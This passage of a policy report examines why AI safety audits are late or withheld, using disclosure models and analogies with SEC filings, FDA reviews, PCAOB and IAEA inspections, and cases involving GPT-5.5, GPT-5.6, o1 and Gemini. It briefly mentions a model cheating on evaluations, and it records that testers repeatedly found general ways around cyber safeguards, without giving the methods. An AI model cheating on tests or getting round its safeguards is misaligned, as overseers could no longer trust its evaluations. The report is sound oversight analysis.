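| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 | 90 | 90% |

More audit capacity raises *q*, the share of audits that are finished, and developers then withhold a smaller share of the finished audits. They withhold 41% of them when *q* is 0.5 and 9% when it is 0.99. Silence also becomes stronger evidence that a developer is withholding an audit. Over the same range of *q*, the share of silent developers who are doing so rises from less than half to nine in ten.

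The total number of hidden results can still rise at first as more audits are finished. If one developer in ten has a finished audit, about 49 of the 1,000 are hiding results, because few have any to hide. The number peaks at 250 when three-quarters have a finished audit (*q* = 0.75), then falls. A government that expands auditing from a low base could therefore see more concealment for a while even if developers are as honest as before.

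A developer that really is still waiting for its audit is hurt by other developers' silence. Its model is as likely to be safe as any other, so a fair rating would be 0.5, but the public rates it at 0.41 when *q* is 0.5 and at 0.09 when *q* is 0.99. The developer would gain by proving that its audit is unfinished, for example by having the auditor confirm the dates.

Dates would also help if the findings stayed secret. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that an agreement could let the developer block publication of the findings but still require disclosure of the engagement's purpose and dates. If the dates showed when the auditor had finished, readers would know that findings existed, just as Grossman's apple buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. They could then draw their own conclusions from the developer's silence, even without a formal rule of adverse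 inference.

### Choosing the moment to publish

A developer can also hold a result until a better moment. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, studied firms that can publish before or after related outside news arrives. They found that bad market news can prompt firms to publish immediately, while good news slows them down.

For example, a developer might withhold a mediocre audit result because it is slightly worse than the public assumes. Then a competitor's similar model causes an accident, and the public becomes suspicious of all such models. The result is now better than people expect, so the developer publishes it.

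A developer may delay publishing even a fairly good result. Acharya explains in a summary of the research that a firm can't take back what it has published, so publishing early gives up the chance that outside news will raise the firm's value even more while it stays silent. Firms may disclose nothing before an expected announcement. If a developer holds its report until a government institute has published tests of similar models, the report may not be bad.

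A developer that publishes an audit straight after bad news may reveal that it had been withholding the report. Jung and Kwon made the same observation about managers who respond to bad news by disclosing that things are less bad than feared. The date on the report could show how long the developer had it. But the developer may have been reviewing the report for publication in good faith and sped up the review because the public suddenly wanted an answer.

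Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2014) found in *Not Only What but Also When* that investors interpret later disclosures more favourably. Their model has two periods and two results, which the firm may learn at different times. If an audit covers biology and cybersecurity, and only the biology result is published, readers have to guess whether the developer is hiding a bad cybersecurity one.

If the biology result comes out in the second month, readers can rule out that the developer already had, in the first month, a cybersecurity result good enough to publish alone then, or it would have published it. Some of the results this rules out would have been too poor to add in the second month. Those results are worse than readers' average estimate of the missing result, so ruling them out raises that estimate.

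This conclusion is hard to apply to AI audits because, in the model, the time a result takes to arrive doesn't depend on how favorable it is. Alarming findings take auditors longer, so a late AI audit is somewhat more likely to contain bad news. The two effects work in opposite directions, and a reader can't assume either is larger.

An easier prediction to use from the 2012 draft is that managers who care more about the short-term share price, for example because they are about to issue new shares, tend to publish more in the first period. A developer preparing to raise money should likewise be willing to publish a result it would otherwise withhold. If it has a finished audit and still doesn't publish it, the result is probably poor.

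### How well do the models fit AI audits?

An AI audit usually produces several results, since it may cover several dangers, with many tests of each. The developer can choose which results to put in its system card. In Milgrom's model, a buyer can take in only some of the available results. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Readers of a system card can reason the same way only if they know how many tests were run. If they know that it describes three of ten comparable tests, they should assume that the other seven went no better than the worst of the three.

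A developer may also be unsure which results count as good. A finding that a model can do many hours of work on its own might please investors but worry regulators. Bond and Zeng (2018) study silence by firms that are unsure what their audience prefers. They also cite research finding that the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings, while relatively good ones did so to stand out from worse competitors. A developer with an excellent reputation might similarly see no need to publish a good audit.

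A larger difference is that developers can influence *q*. They decide when to grant access, and they affect the supply of auditors through what they fund and the salaries they offer the same specialists. A developer that already suspects a bad result gains from keeping *q* low. A low *q* would not help a developer that knew nothing about its model's safety, provided the public knew *q*. The public's ratings would then be right on average, so the lower rating the developer would get if it were still waiting would offset the gain from hiding a bad result.

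Developers with something to hide gain even more if the public underestimates *q*. Suppose people believe that half of all audits are finished when the true figure is nine in ten. They estimate the average safety of silent developers at 0.41, when it is 0.27, and think that 29% of them are hiding a result, when 79% are. Exaggerating the shortage of auditors therefore helps developers with bad models, even if those developers didn't spread the exaggeration.

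Leaks make hiding less attractive. Suppose a hidden result has a 20% chance of leaking, and a leak lowers the developer's rating by 0.2 on the safety scale, on top of the effect of the bad result itself. If the public's rating of silent developers stays the same, a developer whose score is up to 0.05 below that rating will now publish, because it has little to gain by hiding. Developers with the worst scores will still hide their results. Leaks should therefore reduce the number of hidden results but lower the average score among those that remain hidden.

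Developers probably hide less than models of voluntary disclosure predict. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, and do so more often than these models can explain. They may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear a lawsuit if they say nothing. Bad news about AI models comes out too, as METR's report on cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol did, but nobody can count the bad results that were never published.

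### What auditors gain from delay and from haste

METR acknowledges that it has an incentive to stay on good terms with developers, which could lead an auditor in its position to put off reporting an awkward finding. The auditor may lose access to the next model if it publishes the finding, or lose its reputation if it plays the finding down. Spending another month on the draft postpones both risks, and outsiders could easily mistake the delay for careful checking.

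An auditor paid by the day earns more from a slow audit, while one paid a fixed fee earns more per day by finishing early. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes other conflicts of interest. An assessor may depend on regular contracts from one AI company, and its staff may hold shares in a former employer or hope for a job at a company they are assessing. The article compares this with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud while auditing the energy company Enron, a client that also paid it millions in consulting fees.

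More auditors could make the problem worse if developers can choose among them. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy researcher Keller Scholl criticises a proposal by Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom. A government would set safety standards and license private auditors, and developers could choose to be certified by one of them in exchange for some protection from liability.

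Scholl compares AI auditors with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused to give the top rating, a bank could go to a more compliant competitor. He expects competing AI auditors to apply the minimum rules the government allows while "optimizing for speed and cost for their clients". Customers might not object, because some would assume that the developer of a lightly audited product had put more work into its features, and much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people other than the customers.

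If Scholl is right, competition would make audits quick and lenient rather than late. A developer that can't release a model until its audit is finished would be especially tempted to choose a fast auditor, because it loses income every week it waits. Finishing on time is therefore poor evidence that an audit was honest, and a policy that punished only lateness could encourage auditors to finish before they found any problems.

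Supporters of private auditing can reply that a government could withdraw the licence of an auditor that was too lenient. Scholl points out that the rating agencies were also certified and the penalties for bad ratings would not come for a decade or so. His objection applies better to lenient audits than to late ones. It may take years to discover that an auditor missed a danger, but a regulator with access to the records could discover within weeks that an auditor had held back a finished draft.

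Independent funding more directly addresses a developer's power to choose a compliant auditor. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit and paid for mainly by AI companies, that would select and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to meet set standards and rotate between companies after a fixed period. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a top company by their estimate. A single $50 million contribution would equal about 70% of the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months, so the fund could increase the number of auditors as well as their independence.

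Scholl objects to a related remedy, assigning auditors at random. It would stop developers from shopping around, but it would also remove the competition that is supposed to encourage better methods. A fund that selects auditors on merit could avoid this, since auditors would compete to satisfy the fund instead of the developer. But rotating auditors would make audits and queues longer, because each new auditor would need time to learn a company's systems.

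The fund would still depend on developers for its money, and Koivula and Tlaie want it to take advice from industry. Companies could try to influence its choices, and those that disliked them could stop contributing unless a law required them to pay. Auditors would also still depend on a developer's goodwill, because the developer would decide when to open access to its next model.

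## How do other inspected industries tell an overloaded inspector from an obstructive company?

Inspectors in other industries also depend on the people they inspect. A financial regulator must wait for a company to send its accounts, and a nuclear inspector can't take samples in a workshop until someone lets them in. These industries have argued for decades about who causes delays, and some have rules for recording the answer.

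### Late company accounts

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must file audited accounts every year and shorter, unaudited ones each quarter. A company that misses a deadline must send the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a notice, Form 12b-25, within one business day. The rule, as published on FindLaw, requires the company to give its reasons "in reasonable detail". If the company also states that it could not have removed the cause without unreasonable effort or expense, it gets 15 extra calendar days for an annual report or five for a quarterly one. A report filed within the extension counts as on time.

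When the company is waiting for someone else, such as its auditor, that party has to sign a statement of the specific reasons it can't finish on time, and the company attaches the statement to its notice. A company therefore can't claim the extension by blaming a slow auditor unless the auditor confirms the delay. Beth Barnes of METR expected that an AI auditor and a developer would usually want to explain a missed evaluation publicly, but no comparable rule requires them to.

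*SEC Filings, Regulatory Deadlines, and Capital Market Consequences* (Bartov and Konchitchki, 2017) describes the SEC's filing extension as effectively automatic for any company that files a complete notice on time. The SEC does not decide in advance whether the company's reason is good enough, but the written reason becomes useful later, when it can be checked against events.

In April 2021, the SEC charged eight companies that had given notice that a financial report would be late without mentioning that they expected to correct their accounts (SEC 2021). Each announced a correction 4 to 14 days later, and the SEC concluded that the expected corrections were among the main reasons for the delays. It found the companies by using data analytics to look for corrections announced soon after such notices. The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid $25,000 or $50,000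 each, $275,000 in total. According to WilmerHale's *Recent SEC Enforcement Activity Serves as a Reminder* (2023), the SEC brought five similar cases in August 2023, with gaps of 3 to 21 days and penalties of $35,000 to $60,000.

The short gaps make these cases persuasive. A company that announces a correction four days after its notice very probably knew about the problem when it wrote the notice. If the gap were four months, the company might have found the error in the meantime. But a search for short gaps mostly catches companies that admitted their errors quickly, and those that hid errors for longer would be harder to find.

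Nobody knows how many other notices left out the real reason. Audit Analytics' *SEC Enforcement Highlights Late Filing Disclosure Risks* reports that only about 2% to 3% of companies that filed a late notice between 2015 and 2020 mentioned a possible correction of an error. The low percentage could mean that few of them had errors to correct or that many didn't disclose them.

Bartov and Konchitchki studied what happened to companies after 2,115 late-filing notices for accounting periods that ended between 2000 and 2008. They used only each company's first notice, because investors might have expected later ones, and left out very small companies. The table shows the companies' reasons for being late. The study measured share price changes from three trading days after the notice, excluding movements that the wider market would explain.

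| Reason in the notice | Share of notices | Average delay | Change in share price over the next 60 trading days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting problems | 49% | 41 days | −1.1%, which could be chance |
| Corporate events, such as staff turnover | 14% | 13 days | −7.3% |
| Both of these | 12% | 31 days | −9.9% |
| Unclear | 25% | 11 days | −8.6% |

Companies that gave unclear reasons for the delay filed their reports soonest, but their share prices kept falling for months. Companies that admitted to accounting problems filed much later, but their prices fell little after the first few days, presumably because investors had understood the bad news immediately. So the length of a delay was a poor guide to how much bad news was still to come, and the stated reason was a better one. Bartov and Konchitchki suggest that some notices "sugarcoated" the real reason. A struggling company might also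 give a vague reason because its managers don't yet know what has gone wrong.

Most companies promised to file within the extension, but among those that promised, 50% of the companies with late quarterly reports and 23% of those with late annual reports missed the extended deadline. A promise was also nearly useless for predicting which companies would meet that deadline. The study's figures imply that 89% of the companies that met it had promised to, compared with 83% of those that missed it.

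Investors seem to have had better information than the companies' promises to file in time. In the five days around the notice, share prices fell by 3.5% at companies that later broke that promise and by 1.7% at those that kept it. Investors could not yet have known which companies would file in time, so they must have been judging by something else, such as a company's recent performance.

Share prices also fell further for late quarterly reports (2.93%) than for late annual ones (1.96%). Quarterly accounts are shorter and need no audit, so Bartov and Konchitchki suggest that investors saw failing to produce them as a sign of deeper trouble. By the same reasoning, a developer's delay over a short checklist is a stronger warning sign than an equal delay over an unfiltered model.

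In *Did Accelerated Filing Requirements and Sox Section 404 Affect the Timeliness of 10-K Filings?*, Impink, Lubberink and colleagues (2012) found a link between late annual reports and poor bookkeeping. About half of the companies with weak internal controls, the checks meant to keep accounts reliable, filed late. Shorter deadlines were not associated with any change in how often companies were late. The researchers also found that share prices fell further when managers gave no meaningful explanation for the delay, which they consider consistent with managers withholding bad news. The study measured share prices and profits, so it doesn't show how often late companies went on to correct their accounts.

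AI companies and auditors could copy the notice without waiting for a law. The side that missed an agreed date would publish a short statement the next day, naming the missing item and the party responsible for it. The other side would sign the statement. Even a dishonest statement would be useful, because a later report or a former employee might contradict it.

Enforcement would be much harder to copy. Listed companies have public deadlines, while the dates in an AI audit contract are usually secret. The SEC can also search many notices for suspicious patterns. Bartov and Konchitchki started with 49,233 before narrowing their sample, and there are far fewer AI audits. Most importantly, a listed company eventually has to publish its accounts or face penalties that can include losing its stock exchange listing. A developer with a bad audit may never have to publish anything, so the facts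 that would disprove its excuse may never come out.

### Two clocks for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. For a moderate-risk device that resembles one already on the market, a company usually files an application called a 510(k). The FDA aims to decide within 90 "FDA days", which are the days the application is with the agency. If reviewers need more information, they put the application on hold, and the count stops until the company sends a complete answer. The company has up to 180 days to do so.

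This is a split clock, a record that assigns each day to the party that had to act next. In the hypothetical timeline below, the FDA accepts an application on 1 March and clears the device on 25 October.

| Period | What was happening | FDA days | Company days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March to 30 April | The FDA reviews the application, then asks for another safety test | 60 | 0 |
| 30 April to 27 September | The company runs the test and sends the results | 0 | 150 |
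| 27 September to 25 October | The FDA reviews the results and clears the device | 28 | 0 |
| Total | | 88 | 150 |

The device waited 238 days for approval, but the FDA used only 88 of those days and met its 90-day goal. Hiring more FDA reviewers would do little to speed up such a decision, because even an instant review would have left a wait of 150 days.

The split does not show whether either side used its time well. The company may have spent its 150 days on a test that takes five months, or on a two-week test that it put off. The agency's request may also have been unnecessary. An agency that is about to miss its target has a reason to ask another question, since that stops its clock. It is therefore important to publish the total time as well, as the FDA does, because the total would reveal an agency that met its targets by sending applications back to companies.

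The European Union has a larger backlog and has found it harder to say who caused it. Certification organisations called notified bodies assess most higher-risk devices there, and the manufacturers choose and pay them. A 2017 regulation tightened the rules and required new certificates even for devices already on sale. The European Commission reported that by October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new rules and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. About 17,000 old certificates were due to expire between January and May 2024.

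Manufacturers complained that there were too few notified bodies and that certification took more than a year. The notified bodies replied that many applications arrived incomplete. The EU accepted both complaints when it changed the law in 2023, saying that the notified bodies lacked capacity and that many manufacturers, especially small ones, were not properly prepared.

The backlog figures can't show how much each side contributed. Roughly 6,000 applications had not led to a certificate, but some were waiting for an assessor and others for missing documents from the manufacturer. If every notified body had published how many days it and the manufacturer each took on each application, outsiders could have seen which kind of waiting was more common. They would still have needed a rule for when an application is complete enough to start counting the assessor's days. Without one, an overloaded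 notified body could keep rejecting applications over small details, and a manufacturer could reserve a place in the queue with an almost empty file.

The 2023 law moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for most of the riskiest devices and to the end of 2028 for most others. To benefit, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and sign an agreement with one by 26 September 2024. The extension therefore helped manufacturers who were waiting for a notified body and excluded those who had never applied. These conditions were less useful for identifying a manufacturer who applied on time and then sent its documents slowly.

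A split clock would suit AI audits well because work passes back and forth between the developer and the auditor during access, questions, drafting and publication review. If an auditor received a model five days late and then waited three weeks for the developer's lawyers to review its draft, all 26 days would count as the developer's time. The weeks the auditor spent looking for a free team would count as its own. The record of these times need not reveal anything about the model.

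AI audits are harder to time than device applications because an auditor can be working and waiting on the company at once. For example, it may be testing a model's hacking skills while it waits for an overdue unfiltered version for its biology tests. A separate clock for each test would solve this, but it would add paperwork for auditors that are already short of staff.

Someone also has to track how long each side takes to respond. The FDA does this itself, but companies know when they sent and received each letter and can dispute the FDA's record. An AI auditor that depends on the developer for its next contract might hesitate to dispute the developer's record, so it would be safer for both sides to log each request and answer on the day it is sent.

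The same company delay would also mean different things in the two industries. A device company can't sell its device until the FDA clears it, so it has little reason to waste 150 days. A long delay is more suspicious when an AI company can release its model before the audit is finished, though a split clock could not by itself show that the delay was deliberate.

### Chinese audit firms and a formal finding of obstruction

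The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that the US Congress created, inspects the accounting firms that audit companies on US markets. It inspects foreign firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but it did not get complete access to firms in mainland China and Hong Kong until 2022.

In 2020 Congress gave the PCAOB more leverage with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. If the PCAOB found for three years in a row that a foreign government was preventing complete inspections, companies audited by the affected firms would lose the right to trade on US markets. The PCAOB then had to decide what counted as preventing a complete inspection. According to an SEC order, it adopted a framework for this, Rule 6100, in September 2021, and the SEC approved the rule that November.

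*PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (Flook, 2021) quotes the three factors in the rule: whether the PCAOB can choose what it examines; whether it gets timely access to the documents and people it considers relevant and can keep and use what it learns; and whether it can carry out inspections in the way US law and its own rules require. Under these factors, the PCAOB has to show only that a foreign authority's position is getting in the way, without having to prove a motive.

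On 16 December 2021 the PCAOB (2021) announced that it could not fully inspect or investigate audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong because of positions taken by the Chinese authorities. Fifteen of the firms had recently signed audit reports for 191 public companies, together worth about $1.9 trillion.

The Chinese authorities said the law required them to review the audit papers before the PCAOB saw them, and let them give access only under a cooperative agreement. According to the report that Flook quotes, the PCAOB replied that it had faced similar legal requirements elsewhere and had reached agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities over more than a decade, but that the Chinese authorities "persistently have taken positions" that prevented agreements from being completed or carried out.

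This comparison is the strongest part of the PCAOB's case. If secrecy laws alone explained the delay, other countries with similar laws should have caused similar delays. The comparison is imperfect because the requirements were similar rather than identical, and China may have had more sensitive companies to protect. But the more than 20 agreements strongly suggest that the legal problem could be solved.

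In August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with two Chinese authorities, then tested whether they would keep to it. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November (PCAOB, 2022). They inspected eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. The PCAOB deliberately chose types of audit that the authorities had previously refused to open, including those of large state-owned companies. It asked for documents on two set dates and received them both times. On 15 December 2022 it withdrew its finding.

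The PCAOB had a team at work within weeks of the agreement, which suggests that a shortage of inspectors had not been the main problem. The threat of a trading ban probably helped, as the PCAOB says, but the PCAOB was also defending a law that had increased its own power. Chinese authorities had already begun to cooperate more in April 2022, four months before the agreement, when they started passing on documents for the PCAOB's investigations.

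The PCAOB's inspectors found many possible deficiencies in the audits, but the PCAOB said their type and number were consistent with its findings from other first-time inspections around the world. On this early evidence, the Chinese firms were not hiding unusually bad work. The authorities may have cared more about controlling sensitive information than about audit quality. An AI developer that refuses access could likewise be protecting something other than a dangerous result.

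AI auditors could follow the same steps as the PCAOB, which published its definition of adequate access, applied it, and, after the other side promised to cooperate, tested that promise with requests it expected to be difficult. If a developer that had refused an auditor an unfiltered model later announced a more open policy, the auditor could ask for the model again instead of treating a friendly meeting as proof. Regular review would also be fair to developers. At least once a year, the PCAOB must reconsider whether it has adequate access, and its *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* lists no findings currently in effect.

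Comparing AI developers with each other would be weaker than comparing more than 20 foreign authorities, because there are only a few leading developers. If they all refused the same kind of access, each refusal would look normal. An auditor could still compare how one developer treats different auditors, or how it treats the same auditor before and after an unfavourable report.

The legal difference is larger. US law gave the PCAOB the right to inspect these firms, and Congress had set a severe penalty for obstruction. An AI auditor that works by voluntary agreement often has no right to the access it wants. If it publicly accused a developer of obstruction, the developer could hire another auditor. A government body would be better placed to make a finding of obstruction. It would also need independence, since in the Chinese case the obstruction came from governments rather than from the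 companies or their auditors.

### Iran and the Kalaye Electric workshop

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not secretly use nuclear material for weapons. In February 2003 it asked Iran about a workshop in Tehran owned by the Kalaye Electric Company. Public reports suggested that Iran might have enriched uranium there, increasing the share of the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Iran said the workshop had made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but that nobody had used nuclear material with them there or anywhere else in the country.

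The IAEA asked to visit the workshop and take environmental samples, which can reveal microscopic particles of uranium on surfaces. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (June 2003) records that Iran at first refused. Iran argued that such visits were compulsory only for countries with an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and it did not yet have one in force.

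Iran's argument had some basis. The IAEA's own report says that Iran did not have to declare a workshop that made centrifuge parts, and the agency based its request on Iran's stated policy of transparency. The refusal alone did not show whether Iran was hiding something or only objected to giving inspectors more rights than it had agreed to.

Iran then let inspectors into part of the workshop in March and all of it in May, but did not let them take samples. In July it refused sampling again and said it needed time to propose a comprehensive solution. Inspectors finally took samples during a visit from 9 to 12 August, more than five months after the first request.

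By then the workshop had undergone "considerable modification" since the inspectors' first visit in March, according to a further IAEA report dated 26 August 2003. Iran said it was turning a storage facility into a laboratory. The IAEA warned that the changes might make the sampling less accurate and limit its ability to check what had happened there.

The samples still contained particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, which did not match the material Iran had declared. In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at the workshop in 1999 and 2002. It also admitted that the tests had used the 1.9 kilograms of gas that inspectors had found missing from two cylinders in March. Iran had previously blamed leaking valves for the loss.

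The particles alone would not have proved that Iran's earlier account of the workshop was false. Inspectors had already found highly enriched uranium at Natanz, another Iranian site, and Iran said that imported equipment had arrived contaminated. PBS (2003) reports that an IAEA spokesman wanted to examine every possible explanation and warned against "jumping to conclusions". His caution was sensible, because later IAEA work broadly supported a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched particles. Iran's admission about the tests is better evidence than the particles.

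The IAEA also had good reasons for suspicion before the samples came back. Its experts visited in June and judged that Iran could not have reached the level of technology at Natanz from public information and computer simulations alone, without testing centrifuges with uranium gas. Iran also changed its account. It had told the agency that its development work began in 1997 and relied on open sources, but in August it said it had decided to start the programme in 1985 and had received centrifuge drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987.

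The IAEA could build this case partly because it recorded the date of each request and reply. Its records show that inspectors had repeatedly asked for samples and were waiting for permission, so a shortage of inspectors can't explain the five-month wait. An AI auditor could keep similar records with little effort. It could also ask its own specialists whether a developer's explanation is technically plausible, as the IAEA did with the claim about simulations.

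The alterations are harder to apply as a warning sign in AI. Rebuilding a workshop between a request and an inspection is unusual, but developers change unreleased models all the time, often to make them safer. If an auditor asks for a model on Monday and gets a newer version on Friday, the developer is not necessarily hiding evidence. The auditor would have more reason to worry if the developer refused to let it test Monday's version as well, or had deleted the records of how people inside the company had been using that version.

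A deleted model also leaves nothing like uranium dust for a later inspector to find. The developer would have to save a copy of the model and its usage records at the time of the request. It could also give the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When the auditor got access, even five months later, it could compute the code again to check that it had received the model it asked for.

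## Why were some tests before model releases short or unfinished?

In April 2026, UK AISI tried to check whether OpenAI had repaired a weakness in GPT-5.5. It received the model it had asked for but was unable to test it.

### GPT-5.5 and the missing re-test

Before the launch, UK AISI tested how good GPT-5.5 was at hacking and how well its safeguards kept ordinary users from exploiting that skill. OpenAI reports in the system card that the model solved 90.5% of AISI's expert-level tasks when given five tries at each, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4. In one of ten attempts, it also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. The simulation lacked many of the defences a real company would have, but the safeguards still mattered a great deal because OpenAI was about to offer the model to the public.

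AISI found a general way around OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but "a configuration issue in the version provided" kept AISI from verifying that the final set-up worked.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 23 April | AISI finds the weakness, OpenAI changes the safeguards, and AISI is unable to verify the final version |
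| 23 April | OpenAI publishes the system card and discloses the missing check |
| 24 April | OpenAI adds details of the safeguards for software developers who use the model |
| Around the end of April | AISI publishes a post on GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities |
| End of May | The card still has the same paragraph about AISI and no re-test |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases the successor, GPT-5.6, to the public |
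| Late October | AISI's blog lists no re-test of GPT-5.5's safeguards |

The first row is missing at least four dates. Outsiders don't know when AISI reported the weakness, when OpenAI sent the repaired version, when anyone noticed the fault, or how much time was left before launch. If AISI noticed the fault ten hours before launch, there was little time to fix it, but if it noticed ten days before, OpenAI would have a lot more to explain.

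The accounts also differ on where the fault was. OpenAI mentions it only in the copy it gave AISI, while The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* places it in "the deployed version", which would mean that the public's copy was misconfigured. OpenAI's more limited description is safer to use because The Decoder was summarising AISI's findings at second hand.

That description gives fairly clear answers to the first two questions about a late audit. The check was cut short because it was unfinished at launch, whether or not the two sides had agreed on a date. AISI was waiting for a working copy that only OpenAI could supply.

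The delay was probably avoidable, because OpenAI chose the launch date. Retrying a known attack is quick, and AISI had needed only six hours to find this one. Postponing the launch by a few days would probably have been enough to check whether the repair worked, though a thorough search for new weaknesses would have taken longer. No release gate required OpenAI to wait, and waiting would have cost it sales.

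Much of the record is consistent with OpenAI having made an honest mistake rather than intending the check to fail. GPT-5.5's safeguards had several layers, including the model's own refusals, a fast filter that picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model that reviewed them. OpenAI changed this system several times before launch, so someone could plausibly have assembled the test copy wrongly. OpenAI had also given AISI a version of the model that refused fewer cyber requests, which a company trying to avoid scrutiny would be more likely to withhold. OpenAI disclosed the failed check in its own system card, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem because AISI could have revealed the problem itself.

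Deliberate delay would have left different evidence. Messages might show that OpenAI knew about the fault before it sent the copy, that AISI asked for a corrected one and got no answer, or that OpenAI brought the launch forward after hearing about the weakness. Nobody has published such evidence.

OpenAI says that other outside testers had also attacked the cyber safeguards, and that the "final launch configuration" blocked every serious attack OpenAI had verified from their work. A working copy of the final version therefore existed by the time OpenAI wrote the card, and an investigator would want to know why AISI did not get one. There could be an ordinary explanation, such as AISI using a separate connection that engineers had to configure by hand, or the final version being ready only hours before launch.

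OpenAI's claim also covers only the attacks those other testers found, not whether the final version blocked AISI's attack. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He conceded that the new safeguards might be robust and that OpenAI could still ban suspicious users. His main complaint was that a company could release a model without a successful check, which would be true even if the fault was an accident.

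On the fifth question, OpenAI disclosed the original weakness at launch, so the delay did not hide it, but it remained unknown whether the weakness was still there.

An honest mistake in April should have been easy to fix in May, but neither OpenAI nor UK AISI has reported a re-test of GPT-5.5's safeguards. By the end of May, OpenAI had corrected a sentence in the card that named the wrong model and added a passage about business customers, but had not changed the paragraph about AISI. UK AISI has published dozens of posts since April, and none of those it lists is about a re-test.

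The lack of a re-test is harder to explain than the original fault, but it isn't clear evidence against OpenAI. AISI may have repeated the test privately or decided that its staff were more useful elsewhere. By early June, OpenAI was already giving outside testers access to GPT-5.6, so a re-test of the older model would soon matter less. Either organization could resolve most of the uncertainty by saying whether AISI had asked for another copy.

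### Several rounds with GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in two stages, to a small group of companies on 26 June and to everyone on 9 July. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds and reported weaknesses, which OpenAI then tried to fix. AISI could see the exact wording of OpenAI's rules and how the safeguards were judging each conversation, which a real attacker could not see.

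AISI found general ways around the cyber safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the weaknesses AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to reveal similar ones.

With several rounds, AISI would probably lose one round to a misconfigured copy rather than its only chance to check a repair. But AISI found something every time, so OpenAI must have made its last repairs after AISI's last reported success, and OpenAI does not say that AISI confirmed them. GPT-5.6 therefore seems to have launched with a gap like the one in GPT-5.5's testing, though readers of the card learn far more about it.

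A developer's final repair will go untested whenever testing ends at a launch date rather than after a round in which the auditor finds nothing. An untested final repair is therefore weak evidence that the developer was avoiding the auditor. The evidence would be stronger if the developer had let auditors test its final repairs on earlier models and stopped doing so after a bad result.

OpenAI does not say when AISI's rounds took place. They may have begun before 26 June, even though OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published that day, has no section on them. The card also has no section on four private testing organisations, which had been at work since 3 June and were given a section later. The lack of a section on AISI's rounds therefore does not establish that they took place in the two weeks before the wide release.

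The private testers had 36 days between first access and the wide release, including 13 days after the limited release began. OpenAI says it limited the release at the US government's request. If OpenAI would otherwise have released the model to everyone on 26 June, that request gave the testers those 13 days, more than a third of their total.

### Earlier cases: o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Short tests were a problem well before 2026. METR spent roughly ten days testing OpenAI's first o1 models in 2024 and, according to Michael Chen's list, had only six days with o1-preview itself. METR ran the models as agents, giving them tools and letting them work through tasks alone. Many of the failures, such as a model misusing its tools, looked fixable, but METR ran out of time before fixing them all. It said it could not confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do.

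Unfinished work of this kind can make a model look safer than it is, because a better set-up might have let it complete more tasks. But extra checking led METR to lower its estimate of GPT-5.4's abilities, so a shortened test does not necessarily err in the developer's favour.

Both OpenAI and METR contributed to the shortfall in the o1 test. OpenAI decided when METR got access, but some of the faults were in METR's own set-up, and METR had only about 20 employees that spring. METR might have fixed more of them with a larger team, or with a month instead of ten days. There is no public sign that OpenAI chose the short window to keep METR from finding something.

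Google was late to publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released the model on 25 March 2025 without one. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model's safety, and that a card would follow when the model was generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a fuller one on 28 April.

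Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complained that the first card was sparse and arrived weeks after people could use the model. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking promises about openness it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, though it told TIME it had shared the model with UK AISI only after releasing it.

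Whether the card was late depends on which rule applies. Google's own rule did not require it until the experiment was over, but critics read the Seoul promises as requiring it when the public got the model, and calling a release experimental does not make the model harder to misuse.

Only Google could publish the model card, and if it had already done the safety tests, it could presumably have published at least a summary immediately. The delay was a choice, since Google described it as policy. It also benefited Google, which could collect users' reactions before it had to document the model. But Google would have benefited in the same way if the model had been perfectly safe, and nothing public shows that it was holding back a bad result.

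### When the US government held up releases

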